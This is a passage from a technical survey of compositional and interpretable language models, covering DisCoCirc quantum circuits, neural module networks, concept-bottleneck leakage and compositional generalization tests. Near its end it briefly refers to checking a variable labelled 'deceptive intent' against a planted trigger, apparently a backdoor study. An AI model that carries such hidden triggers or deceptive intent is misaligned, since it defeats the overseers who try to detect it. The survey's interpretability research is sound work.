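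Coecke and colleagues left practical implementation for later. Sadrzadeh and Grefenstette's *A Compositional Distributional Semantics, Two Concrete Constructions, and some Experimental Evaluations* (2011) presents ways to build the vectors and tests them in two experiments on choosing the right sense of a word.

The usual solution was to reduce the cube to a square grid of 300 × 300, or 90,000 numbers. In what Milajevs and colleagues call the relational method, a program finds every occurrence of the verb in a corpus, multiplies each number in the subject's vector by each number in the object's, and adds up the resulting grids. The verb's grid then shows which kinds of subject go with which kinds of object. But it lacks the cube's third axis, which represented the sentence, and there are several ways to make up for this. One, copy-object, multiplies the grid by the object's vector, then multiplies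 the result by the subject's vector, number by number. Another, copy-subject, reverses the two roles. The grammar doesn't determine which is right, so researchers had to test them.

### Tensors against addition

Milajevs and colleagues compared seven tensor methods with addition and multiplication. They ran each method on the same three sets of word vectors, so differences in results within a set come only from the method of composition.

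One task was to identify the sense of a verb in context. In "system meets specification", for example, "meets" is closer to "satisfy" than to "visit". Another was to judge how similar two sentences are. Every sentence in both tasks consisted of a subject, a verb and an object, and neither dataset had more than about 200 pairs. The table gives scores for two of the three sets of vectors. Each score is a correlation with human judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

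| Method | Verb sense, count vectors | Verb sense, word2vec | Similarity, count vectors | Similarity, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb alone, ignoring the nouns | 0.325 | 0.107 | 0.602 | 0.561 |
| Addition | 0.275 | 0.149 | 0.732 | 0.689 |
| Multiplication | 0.041 | 0.095 | 0.321 | 0.341 |
| Best of the seven tensor methods | 0.350 | 0.456 | 0.460 | 0.655 |

Tensors helped where the sense of a verb depends on its subject and object. For sentence similarity, addition was the best method with all three sets of vectors. With the count vectors in the table, every tensor method did worse than ignoring the nouns. Taking the best of seven tensor methods also overstates how well tensors perform, since a user would have to choose a method in advance. On the verb-sense task with word2vec, for example, copy-object scored 0.456 and copy-subject only 0.131.

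Milajevs and colleagues tested only addition and multiplication on the larger tasks, which used ordinary language, because tensor methods could efficiently handle only sentences of a fixed structure. Adding word2vec vectors identified paraphrases with 73% accuracy on 1,726 pairs of sentences, compared with 65% for the baseline and 77% for the best published system, which combined eight measures from machine translation. In a collection of about 2,500 telephone conversations, addition identified the function of an utterance, such as a question or a statement, with 63% accuracy, compared with 60% for a simple model based on individual words.

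The vector models learned their dictionary automatically but still had a coverage problem. Addition works on any string of words, but a tensor model needs a parse, a tensor of the right shape for every word and a rule for every construction. Milajevs and colleagues also quote Blacoe and Lapata (2012), who compared addition and multiplication with a neural network and found that "shallow approaches are as good as more computationally intensive alternatives" for phrase similarity and paraphrase detection.

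A 2014 competition tested such models on whole sentences. Its dataset, SICK, has about 10,000 pairs of simple English sentences, mostly adapted from captions of pictures and videos. People rated how related the sentences in each pair were, and labelled whether one entailed or contradicted the other. According to *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014), 21 teams took part. The best system judged entailment correctly for 84.6% of the pairs, and the best relatedness scores correlated at 0.83 with the human ratings. Both winning systems gave a classifier many handpicked measures, including word overlap, and neither relied on a single rule of composition.

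### Recursive networks and the Sentiment Treebank

Richard Socher and colleagues at Stanford kept the parse tree but gave up separate tables for each verb. In their recursive networks, every word and phrase is a vector of the same length, and the same function joins any two neighbours in the tree. For "not very good", the network joins "very" with "good", then joins "not" with the result. The simplest version computes the vector for a phrase made of a and b as

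p = f(W[a; b]),

where [a; b] is the two vectors placed end to end, W is a grid of learned weights, and f squashes each number into a fixed range. With 300 numbers per vector, W has 300 × 600 = 180,000 weights, which serve for every phrase in the language. However, training fits the vectors and the function to one task. Milajevs and colleagues left such networks out of their comparison for this reason, as they wanted methods that would work for any task.

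*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) took sentiment as its task and introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. People rated how positive or negative each of the 215,154 phrases in the parse trees was. Training on these ratings made the network partly readable, because it predicts a sentiment at every node of the tree. An inspector can see whether the predicted sentiment of "very good" changes when "not" is added, but the phrase vectors themselves have no labels.

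A stronger version of the tree-structured network, which also multiplies the numbers in a and b with each other, correctly classified 85.4% of test sentences as positive or negative. The simplest alternative, averaging the word vectors, got 80.1% right.

Models that read a sentence from one end to the other soon caught up with those that follow its grammar. *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Tai, Socher and Manning, 2015) compared an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory, with a version that follows the parse tree. Both used the same pretrained word vectors. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019) reported how a pretrained network did on the same test sentences.

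| Model | Structure it receives | Accuracy, positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | none | 80.1% |
| Recursive network (2013) | parse tree | 85.4% |
| LSTM | word order | 84.9% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | word order | 87.5% |
| Tree-structured LSTM | parse tree | 88.0% |
| BERT, large version | word order | 94.9% |

The tree-structured LSTM scored half a point higher than the two-way LSTM on sentiment, a difference of about nine of the 1,821 test sentences. Its advantage was also small on SICK, where its relatedness scores had a correlation of 0.868 with human ratings, compared with 0.857 for the two-way LSTM. BERT, which used no parse tree, scored about seven points higher than the tree-structured LSTM on sentiment, so trees had become a minor factor. Pretraining may not explain the whole gap, because BERT was also a much larger network of a different type.

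Annotation was less of an obstacle for the tree-structured models than for the logical grammars. They had more than 200,000 labelled phrases to train on, and parsers could supply the trees automatically. The tree-structured models lost most of their advantage because sequence models learned nearly as much from the same data, and then far more from unlabelled text.

### From sentences to texts

Coecke and Clark both later worked at Quantinuum, a company that builds quantum computers. Its researchers now present the program as a way to make AI interpretable. They also argue that quantum hardware suits it, because joining two quantum systems multiplies the dimensions of their spaces, exactly as tensors do. As a result, n quantum bits, or qubits, can represent a vector of 2ⁿ numbers.

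DisCoCat turned each sentence into a vector but had no way to combine sentences into a text. Its successor, DisCoCirc, represents a text as a circuit. Every person in a story is a wire, and every verb is a box on the wires of the people it involves. "Alice turns right" places a box on Alice's wire, and "Bob follows Alice" places a box across both. Each sentence adds its boxes after those of the sentence before, so the circuit for a long story uses the same boxes as the circuit for a short one. In the quantum version, each wire can be a single qubit, and a verb like "turns right" is then a rotation specified by three angles.

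In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) define the kind of transparency they want from such models. They treat a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, together with the computation each one stands for. An interpretation gives these components meanings that people understand. It may only name a component, such as calling a wire "brightness", or it may also explain the values, so that 0 means dark and 1 means bright. A model is compositionally interpretable if it has an interpretation that covers all its components.

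On this definition, having a diagram isn't enough. Tull and colleagues draw one for a transformer too, but its internal parts typically have no meanings assigned in advance. Where the parts do have meanings, the diagram supports several kinds of explanation:

- **Ruling out influence.** In the circuit for "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", no path leads from Claire's wire to the end of Bob's, so nothing about Claire can affect the final state of Bob.
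- **Replacing a part.** A researcher can swap one box for another and observe how the output changes.
- **Rewriting.** If the boxes satisfy known equations, a chain of substitutions can prove why a story leads to a particular answer.

The rewriting explanations depend on the trained boxes obeying the equations, at least approximately, and researchers have to check that they do. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind are "not easy to obtain". They suggest building them for high-stakes decisions, where the effort is worthwhile.

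### The trapped-ion experiment

Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, tested DisCoCirc on artificial stories about people walking, made up of sentences such as "Bob walks west", "Alice walks north", "Alice turns right" and "Bob follows Alice". The question is always whether two of the people are going in the same direction. One dataset uses only north and south, and the other uses all four compass directions.

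The team trained the boxes on stories with up to 8 actors, simulating the circuits on ordinary computers. They then assembled the trained boxes into circuits for larger stories. The two-direction model answered every question correctly in simulations with up to 20 actors. On Quantinuum's H1-1 trapped-ion processor, the team ran stories with up to 30 actors and found no significant drop in accuracy. The four-direction model's accuracy stayed above 80% in exact simulations with up to 20 actors.

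These are impressive results for generalization to longer stories, but the team greatly reduced what the model had to learn. They replaced every name with "person". They defined "goes in the opposite direction of" as "follows" and then "turns around", and in the four-direction model they defined "turns right" as the reverse of "turns left". The two-direction model had to learn only the two starting directions, one kind of turn, "follows" and the questions.

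The team also tested a transformer, an LSTM and GPT-4. All three scored close to 50%, the rate for guessing, on stories with 9 to 20 actors. Duneau and colleagues caution that no fair direct comparison is possible. The two networks they trained had to learn 30 names and received none of the built-in definitions. On the two-direction task, the transformer got only about 66% of its own training stories right, so it had hardly learned the task it was supposed to generalize. It also scored about 61% on the long stories selected for the H1-1 processor but only about 52% on the full set, so the selected stories may have been easier than the rest.

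The team tested GPT-4 on 25 April 2024, submitting the stories in batches of 50. Current models routinely write the few lines of code needed to keep track of thirty walkers, so GPT-4's failure is weak evidence about their abilities.

### What the inspection found

The most useful result on transparency came from inspecting the trained circuits. Each box acts on only one or two qubits, so Duneau and colleagues could plot what it does.

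In the two-direction model, "turns around" should rotate the qubit by exactly 180 degrees. The trained box is slightly off, and its errors add up to an extra half-turn after 30 consecutive turns, or about 6 degrees per turn. "Follows" happens to push a qubit back towards north or south, which clears the error. The model therefore works as long as someone follows someone else often enough, but it becomes unreliable after more than 15 consecutive turns. A test set without a story with that many consecutive turns would not have exposed the fault.

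The four-direction model had a more serious problem because the team gave each actor only one qubit, and recording one of four directions takes two bits. The trained model grouped north with west and south with east, so it effectively had only two directions. It still scored above 80% because few of the stories ended with the two actors at right angles to each other.

The team confirmed this diagnosis by adding a sentence to the end of each story. Adding "turns left" or "turns right" lowered accuracy because it left more pairs of actors at right angles. Adding "turns around" made little difference. Adding "follows" or "goes in the opposite direction of" raised accuracy to 100%, because these phrases set the relation between the two actors directly.

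This is good evidence that readable parts can reveal an error that a respectable score hides. It also shows that naming a part doesn't make it behave as its name suggests. The box labelled "turns left" rotated the qubit by roughly a quarter-turn, as it should, but the rest of the model could not use quarter-turns correctly. Finding this out took the same kind of work as post-hoc analysis, though the design made it much easier.

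### Tasks that share the model's rules

Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, states that building a model along grammatical lines can make it effective at compositional reasoning, provided that the task follows the same rules as the model. To meet this condition, Duneau restricts the study to a fragment of English without idioms, context-dependent meanings or composite nouns.

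The study uses a somewhat harder task from bAbI, a set of synthetic reading comprehension tests. People move between rooms and pick things up, and the questions ask whether a given person is in a given place. Duneau trained quantum circuits and ordinary neural networks arranged according to the same DisCoCirc diagrams. Accuracy fell from 90–97% in training to 70–80% on longer stories and on stories with unfamiliar combinations of synonyms, where guessing would give 50%.

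The two kinds of model scored within 5% of each other on these tests, so the result did not require the quantum hardware. The quantum models did better when familiar words appeared in new combinations. The neural models were more prone to memorising their training data, and which neural design performed best depended on the tuning.

Inspection again explained the errors. Duneau compared small fragments of the circuit to see which ones were equivalent in the model, a method that also works for boxes too large to plot. The quantum model had learned to answer something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" when the question was whether Andrew was there. Longer stories bring more people into the park, so accuracy fell with length. The diagram kept Andrew's wire separate from everyone else's, but the trained model did not use that separation properly.

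Both studies used synthetic stories, and Duneau and colleagues leave training on larger, real-world data to future work. Grammar suits their tasks unusually well because it connects "follows" to the follower and the person followed, which is what one needs to work out who is heading north. But no arrangement of wires would connect drifting off a highway to a car accident. Similarly, a transparent architecture in alignment needs a built-in structure that fits the work it has to do. That fit is easiest to check for a narrow system with explicit rules and hardest for a general-purpose assistant, whose tasks mostly have no written rules to compare the structure with.

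## Networks made of named parts, and whether the parts do what their names say

DisCoCirc connects its boxes according to the grammar of a story. Neural module networks do something similar for questions about pictures. Each module is a small neural network named after a job, such as "find", "relate" or "count". A program translates the question into a sequence of jobs, connects the matching modules and runs them on the image. A person can look at what each module passes to the next. But designers choose the names and the modules learn their behaviour in training, so researchers have to test whether each module does the job it is named after.

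### From a question to a chain of modules

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design. A standard parser finds the grammatical relations in a question, and handwritten rules turn them into a layout of modules. "What color is the truck?" becomes color(truck), so one module locates the truck and another classifies the colour of that region. In a follow-up, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), the program learned to choose among several candidate layouts, using only questions and their answers.

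Most modules pass each other attention, which is a number for each region of the image that marks how relevant the region is. In the 2016 version, find[bird] computes these numbers by comparing a vector for "bird" with the features of every region. The "and" module multiplies the numbers from two modules region by region, which is a graded version of Montague's overlap of two sets. The "relate" module shifts attention from one region to another, and "describe" predicts an answer from the average features of the attended regions.

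The standard test for such systems was CLEVR, which Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built from 100,000 computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders. It has about a million questions, each with a program that produces the right answer. Take "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?" and an imaginary scene with four objects. If every module does its job, the attention changes like this:

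| Module | Large metal sphere | Large blue metal cube, left of the sphere | Small red rubber cube, right of the sphere | Small green rubber cylinder, right of the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find large things | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| keep metal things | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| keep spheres | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| move right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| keep cubes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| name the colour | | | red | |

If the system answered "green", an inspector could look for the row where attention went to the cylinder.

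The design doesn't guarantee that a module does what its label says. Andreas and colleagues call the labels "a notational convenience", because before training the module labelled "cat" is no more a cat detector than a couch detector. They expected training to make each module do the job its label describes, since the same module has to work in many different questions. On SHAPES, their own set of yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes, the system was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. They also found that the colour detectors behaved as expected in the examples they examined.

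Questions about ordinary photographs were harder. On a large dataset of them, the modules alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a network that read only the question. The full system combined the modules with a question-reading network, partly so that it could guess that a bear is brown, and scored 54.8%. An inspector who looks only at the modules misses what the question-reading network contributes to the answer.

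### Accuracy on CLEVR

The original parsing rules failed on CLEVR's long questions. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) replaced them with a network that learned layouts by imitating expert demonstrations. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) trained a program generator on the programs supplied with the dataset. Their system scored 96.9%, compared with 73.2% for the best unstructured model they tested.

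That lead lasted only a few months. FiLM, a general-purpose network from Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), uses no modules and needs no programs. One part takes the question as input and produces two numbers, γ and β, for each feature map F, a grid that records where some visual pattern occurs in the image. The network then replaces F with γF + β, so the question can strengthen or suppress each pattern. The table's scores come from *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which collected scores for other systems and reported its own, and from *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018).

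| System | Named modules? | Programs used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | no | none | 73.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | yes | all | 83.7% |
| People | | | 92.6% |
| Relation network | no | none | 95.5% |
| Johnson and colleagues | yes | all | 96.9% |
| FiLM | no | none | 97.6% |
| MAC | no | none | 98.9% |
| Mascharka and colleagues | yes | all | 99.1% |
| Yi and colleagues | yes, handwritten | 270 | 99.8% |

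Using named modules did not have to reduce accuracy on CLEVR, but it usually required more annotation. The system of Johnson and colleagues scored 96.9% with 700,000 annotated programs and 88.6% with 9,000, while FiLM used none. By the time of *NeSyCoCo* (2024), a modular and an unstructured system were tied at 99.7%, so accuracy on CLEVR no longer distinguished them.

Networks also differ greatly in how much of their working a person can read, and the scores don't reflect this. Johnson and colleagues gave all their modules the same generic design and let them exchange full stacks of feature maps. Mascharka and colleagues point out that this makes the intermediate steps hard to interpret. In their own version, the modules that locate objects can pass on only a single mask over the image. They measured how often the centre of an attended region fell on the right object. This precision was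 0.41 at first, mostly because the modules put faint attention on the empty background, which later modules ignored. A small penalty on attention and a finer image grid raised precision to 0.98 and accuracy from 98.7% to 99.1%.

Even those masks could mislead. In one variant of CLEVR, the training images show cubes only in grey, blue, brown and yellow, and cylinders only in four other colours. After this training, the "cube" module ignored a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder. The model identified shapes correctly 90% of the time in the familiar colours but only 22% of the time when the colours were swapped. Its colour modules held up better, scoring 91% and 84% in the same two conditions. The "cube" module had learned something closer to "cube in a usual cube colour", and no test on images like the training set would have revealed the difference.

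Yi and colleagues avoided the problem by writing the modules in Python. Neural networks convert the image into a list of objects and the question into a program, which ordinary code then runs, so the "count" module does count objects. However, people must list every shape, colour and material in advance. The CLEVR paper had warned that a handcrafted system with explicit knowledge of the dataset's small world might do well on it and still fail in real settings. Yi and colleagues also checked the programs produced by the earlier system from Johnson and colleagues. After training on 9,000 programs, that system recovered only about half of the correct ones, and it tended to produce long, wrong programs that still led to the right answer.

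### Checking modules against an answer key

Before 2020, researchers mostly judged modules by looking at a few examples. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues checked them systematically in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020). In their first dataset, NLVR2, the task is to decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should select. The team gave the network the correct program for every sentence, so any mistake in the intermediate steps came from the modules.

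They used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall that Smatch also uses, to score how well the boxes each module selected matched the experts' boxes. The highest possible F1 was 0.89 because the network could choose only among boxes that an object detector proposed.

The basic network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly but had an F1 of 0.11. In one case the "find" module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet "count" still returned the correct number, three. The modules were not carrying out the steps in the program, and no one could have known this from the accuracy alone.

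Subramanian and colleagues traced much of this to two features of the design. First, the "count" module had direct access to the image features, so it could do work meant for "find" and "filter". They tried one counter that only adds up the probabilities it receives and another, the graph counter, that also learns to ignore overlapping boxes but has fewer than 300 parameters. Second, the vector for each word carried information from the whole sentence. Given a sentence about llamas eating, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. The team removed this context by blanking out the other words. They also pretrained "find" and "filter" on a different dataset that shows where the objects are.

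| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network without modules | 71.7% | |
| Modules with the flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Adding counter | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph counter, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph counter with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most faithful version was 2.5 points less accurate than the flexible counter. That is a small loss, but its average F1 of 0.47 is still far below 0.89. The score also depended strongly on how common an object is. It was 0.71 for dogs, which appear often in NLVR2, and 0.05 for safety pins.

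On DROP, a set of questions about text passages, faithfulness cost nothing. There each module spreads attention over the words of a passage, and the measure is

−Σᵢ log(attention on the i-th correct span),

so lower is better. A module that puts half its attention on a single correct span scores 0.69, and one that puts a thousandth there scores 6.9. Giving two kinds of module, those that find numbers and dates, extra training on their own outputs improved the overall figure from 11.2 to 6.5. The modules without such training improved as well, and the question-answering score went up slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

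Removing a shortcut hurt performance more. One module, "extract-answer", could predict an answer directly from the passage. Removing it from a model trained without programs improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the question-answering score from 63.5 to 60.8. The module had been handling questions that the other modules could not express, much as the question-reading network did for Andreas and colleagues.

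Faithful modules did not reliably generalize better. In three tests on NLVR2 with longer programs or new combinations of modules, the least faithful model tended to do best. On DROP, supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the model was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have had a reason to make the modules faithful on DROP but not on NLVR2.

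### Trees that networks invented for themselves

The tree-structured networks of Socher and colleagues got their parse trees from a parser. Later researchers trained networks to choose their own trees, using only the final task as feedback, and these models often beat the ones that used a parser. This suggested that the networks might have discovered a useful grammar. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) rebuilt two such models and examined their trees in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*

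The task was textual entailment, on the MultiNLI dataset. The stronger model, ST-Gumbel, scores every pair of neighbouring words or phrases, merges the highest-scoring pair and repeats until one phrase is left. The other, RL-SPINN, decides word by word whether to merge what it has read so far. Williams and colleagues compared the resulting trees with those linguists drew for *Wall Street Journal* articles in the Penn Treebank.

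| Source of the trees | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Agreement with the linguists' trees (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel, learned from the task | 69.5% | 19.0 |
| RL-SPINN, learned from the task | 67.3% | 13.2 |
| A similar network that also learns to parse | 68.1% | 54.3 |
| Stanford Parser | 68.2% | |
| Random | 68.0% | 21.3 |
| No tree (LSTM) | 69.1% | |

ST-Gumbel had the highest accuracy, yet its trees matched the linguists' no better than random ones. It grouped "Kings frequently" and "discussed the" as phrases. Five training runs of the same model produced very different trees, with an average F1 of 49.9 between runs, so it had not found a better grammar of its own either. It did show some regular patterns, such as attaching "not" to the next word. RL-SPINN was much more consistent, but only because it nearly always merged from left to right, which makes a tree-structured network roughly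 equivalent to one that processes the words in order.

Random trees came within 0.2 points of the parser's trees, so the tree had little influence on the answer. One reason is that these models read the whole sentence before building the tree, so each word's vector already contained information about its neighbours. When Williams and colleagues removed that step, scores fell to 66.2% with random trees and 67.6% with the parser's trees. The gap grew to 1.4 points, so the structure mattered a little more once the information had to pass through it. Subramanian and colleagues applied the same principle when they blanked out words.

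### Leakage through a labelled variable

A concept module, also called a concept bottleneck, is more direct than a set of neural modules. One network, g, converts the input into a few variables with human-readable labels, and a second, f, predicts the answer from those variables. A model that identifies birds might have variables for "black wings" and "medium-sized". Madsen and colleagues built a concept module into their 8-billion-parameter language model. Training normally uses labelled examples of each concept as well as the final answers, so the variables get supervision that most neural modules lacked, though they can still encode information that their labels don't describe.

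Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give an example with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task is to decide whether a digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so both labels are always 0 and should be useless. The invented numbers below show how one of the variables can help anyway.

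| Digit | Odd or even | True label for "is a 4" | Variable "is a 4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | odd | 0 | 0.030 |
| 2 | even | 0 | 0.006 |
| 3 | odd | 0 | 0.004 |
| 6 | even | 0 | 0.020 |
| 7 | odd | 0 | 0.040 |
| 8 | even | 0 | 0.010 |
| 9 | odd | 0 | 0.090 |

This variable is a perfect detector of 4s on these eight digits, since none of them is a 4 and every value is far below 0.5. But its small values vary with how much each digit looks like a 4. A second network that answers "odd" whenever the variable exceeds 0.025 gets seven of the eight digits right, though it could only guess if it were given the true labels, which are the same for all eight.

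In the real experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues reached 69% accuracy where the labels alone allow 50%. Earlier work had found leakage in models that learn the concepts and the answers together, and had suggested separate training as a cure. But this leak occurred even though they had trained the concept variables first, without reference to odd and even, and then frozen them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes the leak to the data's original geometry, some of which is preserved when the data is compressed into a few graded variables.

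Another experiment used three independent yes-or-no concepts, with the answer "yes" if at least two of them hold. The model had labels and variables for only two. Those two determine the answer only when they agree, so predictions based on them alone can reach an AUC (the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case) of at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because its two labelled variables also encoded information about the third concept.

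Several obvious repairs failed. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled variable for the missing concept, but it did not consistently represent that concept, and the labelled variables stayed mixed. Removing the correlations between concept representations did not stop them from carrying information about each other. Rounding every variable to 0 or 1 would fix the table above, but in their tests even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

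### Measuring leakage, and the case for allowing some

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out the current definitions. Let C be the true label of a concept, Ĉ the model's variable for it and Y the answer. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In the digit table, the true label reveals nothing about whether a digit is odd. The exact value of the variable reveals it completely, one full bit, because every digit has its own value. A similar inequality defines leakage between concepts. In real models the variables are continuous and often consist of many numbers, so researchers have to estimate these quantities. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) develops one information-theoretic approach.

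Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, although the usual aim is to eliminate leakage. If the list for an animal classifier omits "scales", a model that encodes only the listed concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles. On a standard dataset of bird photographs, shortening the list reduced performance most in models that restrict leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model so that its answers are also accurate when someone sets every concept to its true value. Any leakage left after this training is benign, on this account, because people can still correct the model through its concepts.

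This is a good argument for a doctor who wants to enter a finding and get a better diagnosis, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know everything that influenced an answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. That is true, but the leak-free model's missing concepts at least show up as lost accuracy, much as gaps in the old grammars showed up as unparsed sentences. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model exploit misleading correlations, but sets the problem aside because all neural networks share it.

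Some designs add a separate, unlabelled channel for information the concepts miss. CB-LLM, a language model of this type described by Gao and colleagues, uses adversarial training to remove concept information from that channel. This makes it harder for the model to bypass a labelled variable, but does not by itself keep unrelated information out of that variable.

### Why correct answers leave the labels open

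These failures have a common cause in the training objective. If g computes the intermediate values and f the answer, training on answers alone minimises

Σ loss(f(g(x)), y).

Suppose g puts "is a 4" in the first slot and "is a 5" in the second. If we swap the slots in g and change f to swap them back, every answer and the loss stay the same, but both labels are wrong. The objective has no term that differs between the two models. The objective for the trees of Williams and colleagues likewise contained nothing about grammar.

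Labelled concepts add a second term, a penalty for the distance between g(x) and the true labels, which rules out the swap. But when the true label is 0, the usual penalty for an output p is −log(1 − p), which is about 0.09 for the digit 9 in the table, compared with 0.69 for an output of 0.5. The variation that remains in g(x) therefore adds little to the penalty, and f can use it.

Reusing a module across questions also limits what it can learn to do, as Andreas and colleagues had hoped. If find[dog] learned to return only black dogs from a question about black dogs, it would give the wrong answer to "How many dogs are there?" This constraint holds only if the module receives the same input in both questions. If the vector for "dog" also records whether "black" appears in the sentence, the module can return black dogs for one question and all dogs for the other. A powerful later module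 also weakens the constraint, because it can compensate for mistakes in earlier steps.

### Evidence that a label is accurate

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the modules' outputs with correct answers for the intermediate steps, like the experts' boxes in NLVR2, on examples the model has not seen. These examples should include rare cases, since a check on dogs would have shown little about safety pins, and cases that separate the labelled property from whatever usually accompanies it, as the cyan cubes did. Extra supervision can make modules more faithful, but a separate test is still needed to confirm that it worked.

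Interventions test whether the rest of the model uses a variable as its label suggests. Setting a concept to its true value should not make the answer worse. The digit model fails this test. For the digit 9, correcting "is a 4" from 0.090 to 0 changes the answer from the correct "odd" to "even".

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), turns such expectations into formal conditions. If the user judges that a change to the input increases a property, the model's variable for that property must increase too. If a change to the input changes none of the user's concepts, the output must not change either. For example, if the concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", replacing a 7 with a 2 changes neither, so a model that switches from "odd" to "even" must be using something else. Barbiero and colleagues note that adding these conditions to the training loss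 only encourages the model to meet them, while building them into the architecture can guarantee them for every input. Language models they designed on these principles matched the performance of equivalent opaque ones.

Their first condition still depends on the user's judgement of each concept. People can easily say which boxes contain dogs, but it would be much harder to write an answer key for a variable labelled "deceptive intent", because experts would first have to agree on which outputs involve it. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by planting the property themselves, as in the experiment with the year 2024 that Barez and colleagues describe, but a variable that passes on planted cases might still miss cases that arise naturally.

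## Tests of generalization to new combinations, and how large models fared

Researchers built composition into language systems partly to make them readable. Many also expected such systems to handle new combinations of familiar parts and ordinary networks to fail at this, and from 2018 onward they built tests to expose the failure. If the advantage had lasted, developers would have had a reason to use structured models even if they didn't care about transparency.

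### The argument from systematicity

The expectation goes back to a 1988 article by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain its argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire." Anyone who understands this sentence also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann." Fodor and Pylyshyn called this link between abilities systematicity, and asked what explains it.

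A logical system represents the first sentence as I(a, b, c), so it must already have symbols for the relation and the three people, and a rule for combining them. The same symbols and rule also give I(b, c, a), and a designer could block that formula only by adding a special restriction. A neural network, by contrast, may represent the whole sentence as one pattern of numbers in which nothing corresponds to Ann alone. It might handle the second sentence too, but nothing in its design guarantees that.

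Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but objected that the theory of networks didn't explain why all people do. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language of only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could memorise all four, but memorisation would not explain why nobody knows just three. Even opponents such as Paul Smolensky agreed that systematicity follows almost automatically in a symbolic system but takes ingenuity to achieve in a network.

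A test for compositionality must distinguish knowing a rule from memorizing a list. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, describe a method that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed. In a language with ten names and ten predicates, a speaker could understand all 100 sentences by knowing the twenty words and a rule for combining them, or by learning each sentence separately. If a speaker who has met a new name, z, only in the sentence Fz also understands Gz, a memorized list is a poor explanation. Machine-learning tests similarly withhold some combinations of familiar parts from the training data.

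### SCAN, CFQ and COGS

The three best-known tests all require a model to translate its input into another form. In SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, a model turns commands into sequences of actions. In CFQ it turns questions into database queries, and in COGS it turns English sentences into logical formulas. The pairs below show what changes between training and testing.

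| Test | In training | In the test | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | "jump" → JUMP | "jump twice" → JUMP JUMP | "jump" with a modifier |
| CFQ | "Who directed Elysium?" | "What was produced by an art director that M1 and M2 employed?" | the pattern of relations |
| COGS | "A hedgehog ate the cake" (the hedgehog is the eater) | "The girl saw a hedgehog" (the hedgehog is what she sees) | the noun's role |

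SCAN has several such divisions, or splits. In one, the test commands require longer action sequences than any in training. According to *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (2021), CFQ's splits make the patterns in the training and test data differ as much as possible, rather than withholding one particular word or role.

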